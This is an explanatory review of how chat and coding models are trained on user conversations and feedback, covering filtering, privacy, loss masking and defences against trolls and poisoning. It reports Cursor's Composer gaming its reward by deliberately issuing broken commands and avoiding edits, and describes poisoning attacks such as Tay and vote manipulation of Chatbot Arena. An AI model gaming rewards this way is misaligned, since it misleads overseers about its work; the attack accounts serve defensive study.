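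The gains were uneven. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts, and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model is good at interpreting users' messages. Olmo 3 may also have gained little because its earlier training already included many requests from WildChat. Random WildChat conversations also helped Qwen3-8B, though less than WildFeedback conversations did.

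Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. The researchers looked at 24 examples and found that a change of subject had little effect. When a user received a draft email and then asked, "What is 27*4?", A_i was close to zero for every word. When a user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative values. But this user may have been happy with "Hey" until they remembered that their manager would read the email. The calculation doesn't distinguish a change of mind from a mistake, so the model may learn to be formal with people who never asked for it.

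### Coding tools that learn from their users

WildChat's conversations ended long before anyone trained on them, but some coding tools now learn from their users within hours. Programming is a good place to try this because users show what they think of a suggestion by accepting, deleting or changing it.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, learns from the code that programmers end up keeping. When the tool makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the tool takes the code now between those two passages as the right answer. A language model trims this code to a length that the tool could reasonably have suggested, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to write the result through supervised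 fine-tuning, so it imitates the user's final version instead of its own first attempt.

The team trained on 50,000 examples at a time and improved its data processing over five months. Over that time, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the acceptance rate didn't rise just because the tool made fewer suggestions. Among outside customers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The monthly figures follow one product over time, so programmers' growing familiarity with the tool could account for some of the rise. The code that programmers keep also isn't always good. Dong and colleagues worry about "quick hacks" that programmers leave in place because they work for now.

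The code editor Cursor uses acceptance itself as the reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. This kind of training requires users' reactions to the current model, not to an older one, so Cursor has to release each update before it can calculate the next. In the published account, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

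The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if users typed about as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults before release. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison using randomly chosen users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

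These gains are modest, and Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in the reward. It has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid commands. Composer began to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The proportion of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward. Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks easier to catch because real users object when their work does not get done, but the company discovered the second problem through its own monitoring.

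Users' reactions have a less direct role in training GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades suggestions during reinforcement learning, using criteria that reflect what developers seemed to prefer in earlier versions. The team later uses acceptances and dismissals from randomized trials to help decide whether a new model replaces the old one. It looks at several measures together because showing more suggestions can increase acceptances but also interrupt people more.

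One of these trials shows why rewarding a model for users' reactions can be risky. When Microsoft stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that users had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, although the model was the same. If dismissals had been part of the reward, training would have penalized the model for something the editor did.

### Learning from one person at a time

Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person while they use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this using an AI model that both played the user and judged the answers. The simulated user liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the adapted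 model soon adjusted to them. The test therefore shows how quickly the method works, but not how much real people would like the results.

Learning from a user's next message is difficult when that message contains information the model did not have when it answered, such as that the person asking for a pasta recipe was vegan. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by keeping a list of hypotheses about each user. The model has this list both when it answers normally and when it reconsiders the answer after seeing the next message. Training can then teach it to use information it already has about a person, such as a preference for vegan food, instead of guessing.

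A system can also learn from feedback without changing the shared model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each person's preferences as short notes, such as "When doing code generation, use Python." The system uses a set of numbers for each user to choose which notes go into the prompt. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the user's next message count against the notes it chose, and words such as "thanks" count in their favor. With simulated users, the system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative and required less effort from the user. Keywords are a crude way to measure satisfaction, but a misleading message can only affect which notes are used for the person who wrote it.

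When people share a model, training it on one person's messages can change the answers others get. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, the sum of A_i over an answer equals the value the user places on it, minus a correction term. Self-distillation therefore trains the model toward what the person replying wants, and some people want it to mislead others or break its rules. The researchers warn that such users could push a model toward this behavior through repeated conversations. They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals."

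## What must be filtered out before training?

The share of conversations that survives filtering varies widely. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected 46,061 exchanges between people and experimental chatbots. They removed one-character messages, profanity and invalid input, which left 45,179 exchanges, or 98%. WildFeedback, by contrast, keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations.

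Filtering usually starts with cheap checks, because the best judge of a conversation is a large model, which is expensive to run on every conversation in full. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior built from WildChat requests, filtered in stages because having a frontier model read all 3.2 million conversations in the non-toxic release would have cost too much. A small model made the first selection, GPT-4o-mini narrowed it down, and Claude Opus 4.6 read only what was left. The drawback is that the best model never sees conversations the small one wrongly rejected.

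### Consent and eligibility

The first check looks at the account's settings, so no one needs to read the conversation. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that people with ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro accounts can keep new conversations out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls. That switch does not affect the full coding environments people use with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which have a separate setting. Parents can control the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

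According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching training off keeps new and stored chats out of future training runs but does not remove them from runs already under way or from existing models. The company may also train its internal safety models on chats that its classifiers flag, regardless of the user's setting. Chats that a user has rated also stay available for training, according to ConductAtlas, which analyzes companies' terms. For users who allow training, Anthropic (2025) extended storage to five years.

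Account settings let users choose whether OpenAI trains on their conversations, but they give no choice to other people mentioned in them. For example, a tenant can allow training on a letter that names their landlord without the landlord's consent. The rules also exclude some of the most useful material. By default, OpenAI leaves out conversations from business accounts, which presumably contain many of the specialist requests that developers otherwise pay professionals to invent. People who opt out may also ask more often about certain subjects, such as illness or legal trouble, which the training data would then underrepresent.

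### Personal information

Next, developers try to remove names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. Fixed patterns can quickly find email addresses and phone numbers in standard formats, but software needs context to determine whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, to do this. It labels each token using the words on both sides, then masks whatever it has labeled as personal. In OpenAI's example, "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." becomes "private_person lives at private_address."

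The model card, which devtake quotes, warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references. *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an independent overview, adds that it does worse on languages other than English, non-Latin scripts and uncommon names, so people with uncommon names get the least protection. It also masks some public names that it should leave alone. A request for an essay about a politician is of little use if the filter replaces the politician's name with "private_person", and a filter that masked dates would make the complaint "You dropped the date" meaningless.

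Even perfect masking does not make a conversation anonymous. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with the only dentist there has identified themselves without giving a name.

This matters more because people may read the chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation by the news site 404 Media, draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe how contractors rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, and the documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations.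 Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

How often details get through the filters is unknown. Jennifer King, who led the 2025 study of developers' privacy policies, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove or how they clean the data. The safest way to keep a secret from reviewers is therefore to leave it out of the chat, though using the opt-out and avoiding the rating buttons also reduces the risk.

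### Duplicates and spam

Exact copies and prompts with the same opening are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires comparing meaning. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two requests and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *EUDAIMONIA* treated requests with a similarity above 0.85 as duplicates. Removing these and merging identical requests cut 1,047 candidates to 368. The researchers then read the remaining requests and removed another 46, including similar requests that the comparison had missed and requests in other languages that WildChat had mislabeled as English.

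A similarity threshold can also remove requests that need different answers. "Convert 5 miles to kilometers" and "Convert 5 kilometers to miles" contain the same words in a different order. If thousands of people independently ask for help with the same tax form, deleting all but one of their requests hides how many people need that help.

WildChat's repeated Midjourney prompt is easier to deal with. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removed about 70,000 copies from a pool of English prompts, which left 190,000. Jin and colleagues also discarded every user with more than 100 conversations, because users with that many are usually programs. This is a blunt way to judge contributors by their whole record, because it also removes the most dedicated human users, and the logs contain the most evidence about their preferences.

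### Test questions and pasted AI text

If a benchmark question and its answer get into the training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Chat logs are a likely source of such leaks because many people test public chatbots with questions from well-known benchmarks. The usual remedy is to remove examples that share long runs of words with a benchmark. This finds copies but misses translations and rewordings, and it can discard a harmless chat that quotes the same poem or passage as a test question. Leaks can also occur outside the main training set. Yu and colleagues used 470 examples to decide when to stop training, and first removed any that overlapped with AlpacaEval, which they later used to test the model.

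Text from other AI models is harder to identify. Filtering out phrases such as "as an AI language model" catches some of it, but also removes conversations about AI. A competent AI-written paragraph without such a phrase looks like a person's writing. Peng and colleagues excluded questions such as "Who are you?" because the logged answers would train a new model to identify itself as ChatGPT.

AI text pasted into a request does little damage, because the model normally isn't trained to write requests. It matters much more in a correction, which a pipeline may use as an example answer. If a user dislikes an answer and pastes in a better one from a rival chatbot with the comment "It should look like this," such a pipeline would train on the rival's output and count it as human writing.

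### Unsafe content: a worked example

To remove unsafe chats, developers run a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to contain material such as sexual content, threats or instructions for a crime. They treat any chat that scores above a threshold as unsafe. In a hypothetical example, 5% of 1,000,000 chats are unsafe. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

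| | Unsafe chats | Harmless chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 45,000 | 19,000 | 64,000 |
| Left | 5,000 | 931,000 | 936,000 |

Filtering reduced the share of unsafe chats from about 5% to about 0.5%. But 30% of the chats the developer discarded were harmless. Although the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless chat in 50, harmless chats were so much more common than unsafe ones that even this low error rate removed many of them.

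A lower threshold would flag more unsafe chats and more harmless ones. If it caught 98% of the unsafe chats and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only 1,000 unsafe chats would remain, but 95,000 harmless ones would be removed. The developer could instead have a stronger model check the 64,000 flagged chats. This might restore most of the 19,000 harmless chats flagged by mistake, but it wouldn't catch the 5,000 unsafe ones that the first classifier missed. Running a second, different classifier on every chat would catch some of those, as it did in WildChat, where two detectors often disagreed. Both classifiers may still miss harmful examples that someone has deliberately written to look harmless.

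### Whose harmless chats disappear

Filtering mistakes affect some groups more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a pretraining dataset of web pages whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including pages that were neither offensive nor sexual.

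A word list is cruder than a modern classifier, and web pages are not chats, so these percentages cannot be applied to WildChat. However, a classifier learns from people's labels, and if the labelers misread a dialect, the classifier probably will too. This may not show in the average error rate. In the illustration, suppose speakers of one dialect wrote a tenth of the harmless chats, and the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of theirs and 1.3% of everyone else's. The overall rate would still be 2%, but the classifier would remove 7,600 of their chats, which is 40% of all those wrongly removed. The model would then be trained on less of their writing and might serve them worse. A developer can detect this only by measuring the error rate for each group, which is difficult when the logs do not show who the users are.

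### Keep the request, replace the answer

An unsafe request can still be useful for training. Supervised fine-tuning on a request for a phishing email, paired with a good refusal, makes the model more likely to respond that way next time. Deleting every unsafe request would leave the model with no examples of how to respond to requests that people will keep making. A developer also needs requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that contains the word "kill".

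Training on an unsafe example answer, such as a working phishing email, makes the model more likely to write one. A thumbs-up from the fraudster who requested the email has the same effect less directly, by raising the reward for complying with similar requests. An unsafe answer can legitimately be used only as the rejected answer in a preference pair, where training makes the model less likely to produce it. The developer's rules, not the user's reaction, must then determine which answer is labeled as rejected.

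Jin and colleagues applied this principle when they had their model rewrite answers after complaints. They instructed it to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise." Anthropic follows similar reasoning when it trains its safety models on flagged chats, since a conversation that is unsuitable for training an assistant can be useful for training a classifier.

Some replies are only partly harmful. A reply may open with a warning, continue with harmless background and then give dangerous instructions. If a classifier assigns one label to the whole reply, filtering either keeps the instructions or discards the harmless text with them. Scoring each token makes it possible to remove only the instructions, but it requires a classifier that can assess an unfinished reply.

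### Why training skips the user's own words

Keeping an unsafe request is safe largely because the model does not learn to write it. A chat log alternates between a user's messages and an assistant's. If a developer simply trained the model to predict the next token of the whole log, it would learn both parts. Developers therefore apply a loss mask, which gives each token a weight m of 1 if the assistant wrote it and 0 if anyone else did. The loss becomes

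−Σ m_i log p(t_i | all earlier tokens),

where t_i is the token in position i. The model still reads the user's message, because it is among the earlier tokens, but it gets no credit for predicting it. In a chat where the user types "Tell me a joke" and the assistant declines, only the words of the refusal count.

Some training tools do this automatically. Anyscale's *Instruction tuning*, for example, describes a tool that includes only the assistant's tokens in the loss. Other tools leave it to the developer, who can easily forget it. Netflix engineers quoted by sysdesign-wiki warn that the standard software for formatting chats does not specify which parts to train on, and that training on everything makes a model worse.

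In 2021, according to a friend, one developer trained a customer-service model without masking the user messages. In a demonstration for a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual remark. The developer eventually worked out that a user had once said it to the model.

Such embarrassments may be rare. Pretraining already exposes a model to every kind of human writing, so training it to predict some users' messages as well may not do much harm. A more common problem is wasted training. Many logs repeat the same long instructions at the start of every chat, and without a mask, much of the training goes into memorizing them. Early chatbots learned from users' messages on purpose. The self-feeding chatbot imitated messages from satisfied users, which made sense for small talk, where both sides do the same thing, but makes less sense for an assistant, whose job differs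 from the user's.

The mask also gives some privacy protection, since the model is not trained to reproduce an address that appears only in a request. If the answer repeats the address, however, the model is trained to reproduce it. The same applies to names in a shortened letter to a landlord, which would normally contain the same names as the original.

### Low quality

The simplest quality filters are rules about form. Peng and colleagues removed requests that involved images, web searches or running code, or that referred to a document missing from the log. They also removed requests of fewer than five words, answers of fewer than ten words and conversations longer than 20 turns. These rules are fast, and most of what they remove is useless. But the minimum answer length would remove a correct one-word answer to "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" Jin and colleagues set a limit of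 ten turns, although messages late in a conversation are mostly feedback.

Language rules probably discard the most good data. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese. Yu and colleagues kept only English, as did Jin and colleagues. An English-only rule removes nearly half of WildChat, regardless of quality.

Developers can also score each answer with a reward model and keep those above a threshold, but this can skew the mix of subjects. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that in single-exchange examples from the Tülu dataset, answers about mathematics and coding almost never scored below 0, while some answers to requests for advice, brainstorming or creative writing scored as low as −12. A threshold of 0 would therefore leave a set dominated by mathematics and code. Creative writing is the most common request in WildChat, so the same threshold could remove much of what makes users'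 requests valuable. A low score may also mean that the old model answered badly, in which case replacing the answer is better than deleting the example.

A filter can also mistake hard requests for bad ones. *LongRLVR* (2026) trained a model on AI-written questions about long documents. Training on the best-rated questions and answers gave a score of 38.6, compared with 34.8 for the worst-rated. Removing easy questions helped, but removing hard ones brought the score down to 35.8, about the same as with no filter (35.6). The result may not hold for real chats, but it suggests that removing hard requests can cancel the benefit of filtering.

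### Judging a request by its worst answer

The most influential filter for WildChat requests, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), ignores the wording of the request and looks at what a model does with it. Yu and colleagues built pairs for DPO much as RLHI later did, from the best, y_w, and the worst, y_l, of 64 answers that a reward model had scored. A request x stays in the training set only if it passes three tests:

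- r(x, y_l) ≥ a minimum, so that even the worst answer is reasonably good;
- length(y_l) ≥ a minimum, because unclear requests tend to produce short, uninformative answers;
- r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ≤ a maximum, so that the answers do not differ too much in quality.

The reasoning is that a vague request forces the model to guess. Given only the line about buying a junkyard car, it might give advice one time and write a story the next, and some of those guesses will be bad. The researchers chose the three limits by training models with different values and comparing the results.

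Jin and colleagues later set the limits at −1 for the worst answer's score, 1,878 for its length and 1 for the gap. If the length is in characters, 1,878 is roughly 300 words. The scores and lengths below are invented.

| Request | Best score | Worst score | Gap | Length of worst answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a junkyard car | 2.0 | −2.5 | 4.5 | 1,950 | Removed: poor worst answer, wide gap |
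| Step-by-step guide to bleeding a radiator | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2,400 | Kept |
| Shortening a letter to a landlord | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 900 | Removed: too short |

The filter removes the third request, even though it is clear, because a good answer to it is short. The remaining training data would include few requests for brevity, although many WildChat users want concise answers. The limit on the gap also removes some of the most instructive corrections, because the gap is wide when a complaint leads to a much better answer.

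RIP may also remove unsafe requests that a developer deliberately kept, with a safe answer, during the safety step. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 examine the prompts RIP discarded, some were unsafe. Refusals tend to be short, so the length test alone would remove many such requests.

Even so, RIP works well on standard tests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.9 on AlpacaEval before training and 57.8 after DPO on the filtered WildChat prompts. The filter accounted for 9.4 points of that gain, which implies a score of about 48 with unfiltered prompts. Six other filters gave only marginal improvements.

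Yu and colleagues also gave the model the surviving prompts, eight at a time, as examples for writing new ones, and then filtered the new prompts too. Training on these synthetic prompts raised the AlpacaEval score to 60.2. On WildBench, whose requests come from real users, training on the synthetic prompts gave a lower score than training on the real ones (42.5 against 45.6).

### Does filtering pay?

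Jin and colleagues call quality filtering essential, and their experiment is the strongest evidence for it. They trained a model on answers it had rewritten after complaints. Without a reward model to filter the rewrites, it gained 2.5 points on WildChat conversations and 3.3 on standard tests. With filtering, they report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. Their main results imply gains of about 22 points on each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large either way. The filtering combined RIP with a rule that dropped any rewrite scoring below the original answer, and the experiment does not show which mattered more.

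Kleine Buening and colleagues got a milder result with self-distillation. To compare with their WildFeedback results, they also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Untrained | Random chats | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Hard prompts in mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
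| Creative writing | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 62.4 | 63.3 |

Random chats produced about half the gain on the first two tests, almost none on creative writing, and a loss of 0.6 points on hard prompts. Differences this small could partly be chance. Filtered data still did better on all five tests, so filtering helped in both studies, though by different amounts.

The most likely reason is that a useless message does more damage in Jin and colleagues' method than in self-distillation. Their method uses DPO and treats each rewrite as better than the original. For example, a rewrite based on the question about hoods and social classes, which GPT-4o counted as feedback, would bring in social classes, and the resulting pair would teach the model that its first answer was wrong for leaving them out. If the rewrite is worse than the original, DPO trains the model to prefer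 the worse answer. Self-distillation doesn't label the rewrite as better, and a change of subject barely affects the model.

The filters also do different things. WildFeedback selects conversations in which the user reacted to an answer, whether or not the reaction was sensible. Jin and colleagues' filter starts from apparent reactions and removes those that led to poor pairs. Such errors do more harm than missed feedback. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used a reward model instead of users to decide which answer was better, and training on unfiltered prompts still gave most of the benefit.

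A developer who uses people's reactions to label answers therefore needs a strict filter, while one who uses only their requests can use a looser one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that discarding most conversations is no concern because there are so many, which is true of English but may not be true of less common languages. A filter that keeps 3% of chats would leave 30,000 out of a million in English, but only 150 out of 5,000 in a less common language. For users of that language, a developer may do better to have people read the chats than to apply a filter designed for English.

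## Can helpful users be told from careless and hostile ones?

The best-known warning about learning from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Hostile users could clearly make Tay post abuse, but it is unknown whether they also changed the underlying model. Tay has since become a standard example of data poisoning, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) still uses it as one. Users discovered that Tay would post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me," which may have required no learning. Tay also posted offensive replies without that command, including one denying the Holocaust, and these could have come from users' messages or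 from text that Microsoft used before the launch. Microsoft's first statement, which Ingram (2016) quotes, suggested that learning was involved: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft later apologized and blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) noted.

A content filter might have caught much of what Tay posted, but it would miss a user who politely marks good answers as bad. A developer has to look at several contributions from the same person to find that user.

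### Half helpers, half trolls

Ju and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from a mixture of helpers and trolls. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, who made half of them hard to classify, for example by writing insults without swear words. The researchers simulated the users by assigning about ten correctly labeled messages to each one, then corrupting the trolls' labels. Half of the users in each mix were trolls. Each training set had only 200 messages, which kept an otherwise simple task difficult.

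To find suspect labels, the researchers split the training examples into groups. For each group, they trained a model on all the other groups and compared its predictions with the users' labels. One method removed every example on which the model and the user disagreed. Another first removed all examples from users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed the remaining suspect examples.

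The table shows the final classifier's error, averaged over safe and unsafe messages, so that guessing would give 50%.

| Users | What the trolls do | No removal | Suspect examples removed | Users and examples judged together | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | – | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | The same, on messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
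| Lazy trolls | Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Submit only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Judging users as well as examples clearly helped against most trolls. Removing users without checking their individual examples was less effective (23% error with standard trolls), because even a troll who reverses 80% of labels supplies some correct ones. Perfect removal still left an error of 8% with standard trolls, because it left less data to learn from.

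Filtering also had drawbacks. With standard trolls, only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed were bad. The method also raised the error slightly when every user was a helper.

No method beat plain training against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of disguised unsafe messages. A model that has never seen such a message labeled unsafe will probably label it safe, as the troll did. Removing whole users caught 63% of the bad examples without removing any good ones, but the error rose to 38%.

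### Why a user's record helps

A single disagreement with the model is weak evidence against a user because the model may be wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. It will disagree with a perfect helper on 20% of messages and with a standard troll on 68%. If each user labels ten messages, removing those with five or more disagreements will remove 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers, provided the model's mistakes are independent.

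Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each example a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g.

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other examples. The developer removes examples that score below a threshold. When α is 1, the score ignores the user's record, and when α is 0, it depends only on that record. (One sentence in the paper has these the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

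For example, suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives it a 30% chance of being unsafe. Then f is 0.7. With α at 0.5, the score depends heavily on who sent it:

| User's average on other examples | Calculation | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would discard the first user's label and keep the second's, although the model rated both equally plausible. In SafetyMix, this method reduced the error with standard trolls to 15%. It was less effective against users who marked everything safe (17%) or everything unsafe (21%).

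### What BlenderBot learned from the public

Simulated trolls may not behave like real ones, so Ju and colleagues also tested the trust score on messages to BlenderBot 3. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as an example of what hostile users can do. They planned to train their bot on large batches of conversations instead of updating it while people talked to it, which gives developers time to filter the data.

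Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages poor. Of these, 42% (about 13% of all messages) were rude or inappropriate. The rest had other faults, such as being off topic or making no sense, so many of the people who wrote them may just have been careless. The messages had no labels from users, so the researchers used a safety classifier's score for each message in place of f. They identified poor messages more accurately when they took the sender's other messages into account than when they judged each message alone. The test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations.

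In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, on the public's conversations and ratings. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Roughly 30% of the data fell into that group. Crowdworkers judged 75% of people's messages in standard conversations to be good, but only 46% in adversarial ones.

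But people who were rude to the bot often rated it honestly. The table shows how often crowdworkers judged the bot's messages to be good for each type of user reaction.

| User's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

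A thumbs-up was a weaker sign of quality in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, but complaints that a message was off topic or nonsensical were at least as reliable. A developer who discarded every rating from abusive users would therefore lose some good feedback. Crowdworkers and users also often disagreed in standard conversations, so disagreeing with crowdworkers does not by itself show that a user is a troll.

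Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 public thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model predicted crowdworkers' unanimous judgments 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% when users who disagreed too often with a model were removed from the training data. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%. The test favored models trained on crowdworker judgments because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. Even so, paying for a modest number of careful judgments seems to have helped much more than removing unreliable users.

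For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers had a reward model and a safety classifier label the bot's answers as good or bad. They discarded good examples from users who had also written unsafe messages. They then trained the bot to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, and repeated the process three times.

| | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, according to crowdworkers | 85.3% | 94.4% |
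| Inappropriate answers, according to crowdworkers | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Answers that users gave a thumbs-up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Answers that users gave a thumbs-down | 1.63% | 1.40% |

This shows that a chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes many hostile users. It does not show how much removing those users contributed, because Xu and colleagues did not train a full-size version with them left in. In tests with a smaller model, training on everything people typed lowered the reward model's average score for the bot's answers from 83.3% to 79.0%, while training on the bot's own answers, sorted into good and bad, raised it to 90.4%.

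That last model gave better answers overall, but in the most hostile conversations its share of safe answers fell from 64.2% before training to 59.8%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which they had replaced the bot's unsafe answers with a polite suggestion to change the subject. They also trained it not to give this reply in harmless conversations, so that it would not avoid every topic. The share of safe answers rose to 99.6% with no drop in the reward model's score, although the researchers relied on an automatic classifier to judge safety.

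The number of trolls also depends on how a developer presents the system. Before BlenderBot 3's full launch, Xu and colleagues ran a small trial with people recruited through advertisements. These users were much less hostile than those who arrived after news coverage. In the earlier fantasy game, where players earned points for acting in character, most people behaved well.

### New accounts and organized groups

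A user's record helps identify trolls only if they keep the same account. In the earlier example, ten labels per user separated trolls from helpers well. With two, removing users who disagreed with the model both times would catch only 46% of the trolls, and removing users who disagreed at least once would also remove 36% of the helpers. A developer could ignore everyone without a long record, but that would also exclude most first-time users.

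Public rankings of AI models are a good test case because attackers have an obvious motive to cheat. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn visitors' votes between anonymous models into a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attack using 1.7 million real votes. A simple program could recognize a model from its choice of words with over 95% accuracy, so an attacker could vote for it whenever it appeared. Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit 206,000 prompts because the model rarely came up.

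The cost of an attack depends on the number of accounts the attacker needs, the price of each prompt, and the price of building the recognition program, which the researchers put at $440. The account prices and the limit of 100 prompts per account below are invented.

| Defense | Cost of moving from fifth to first |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| 100 prompts per account, at $0.50 an account | $1,470 |
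| 100 prompts per account, at $10 an account | $21,040 |
| A new prompt every time, at the researchers' estimate of $2.20 each | About $453,000 |

A limit on each account therefore achieves little if accounts are easy to get. Requiring a phone number or an established social media profile makes them harder to get, and is little extra work for honest users because most already have one. But some people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would make the data less representative. Requiring new prompts works in this example because the attacker has to train a recognition program for each prompt. It would not stop a company that had hidden a recognizable pattern in its own model's text.

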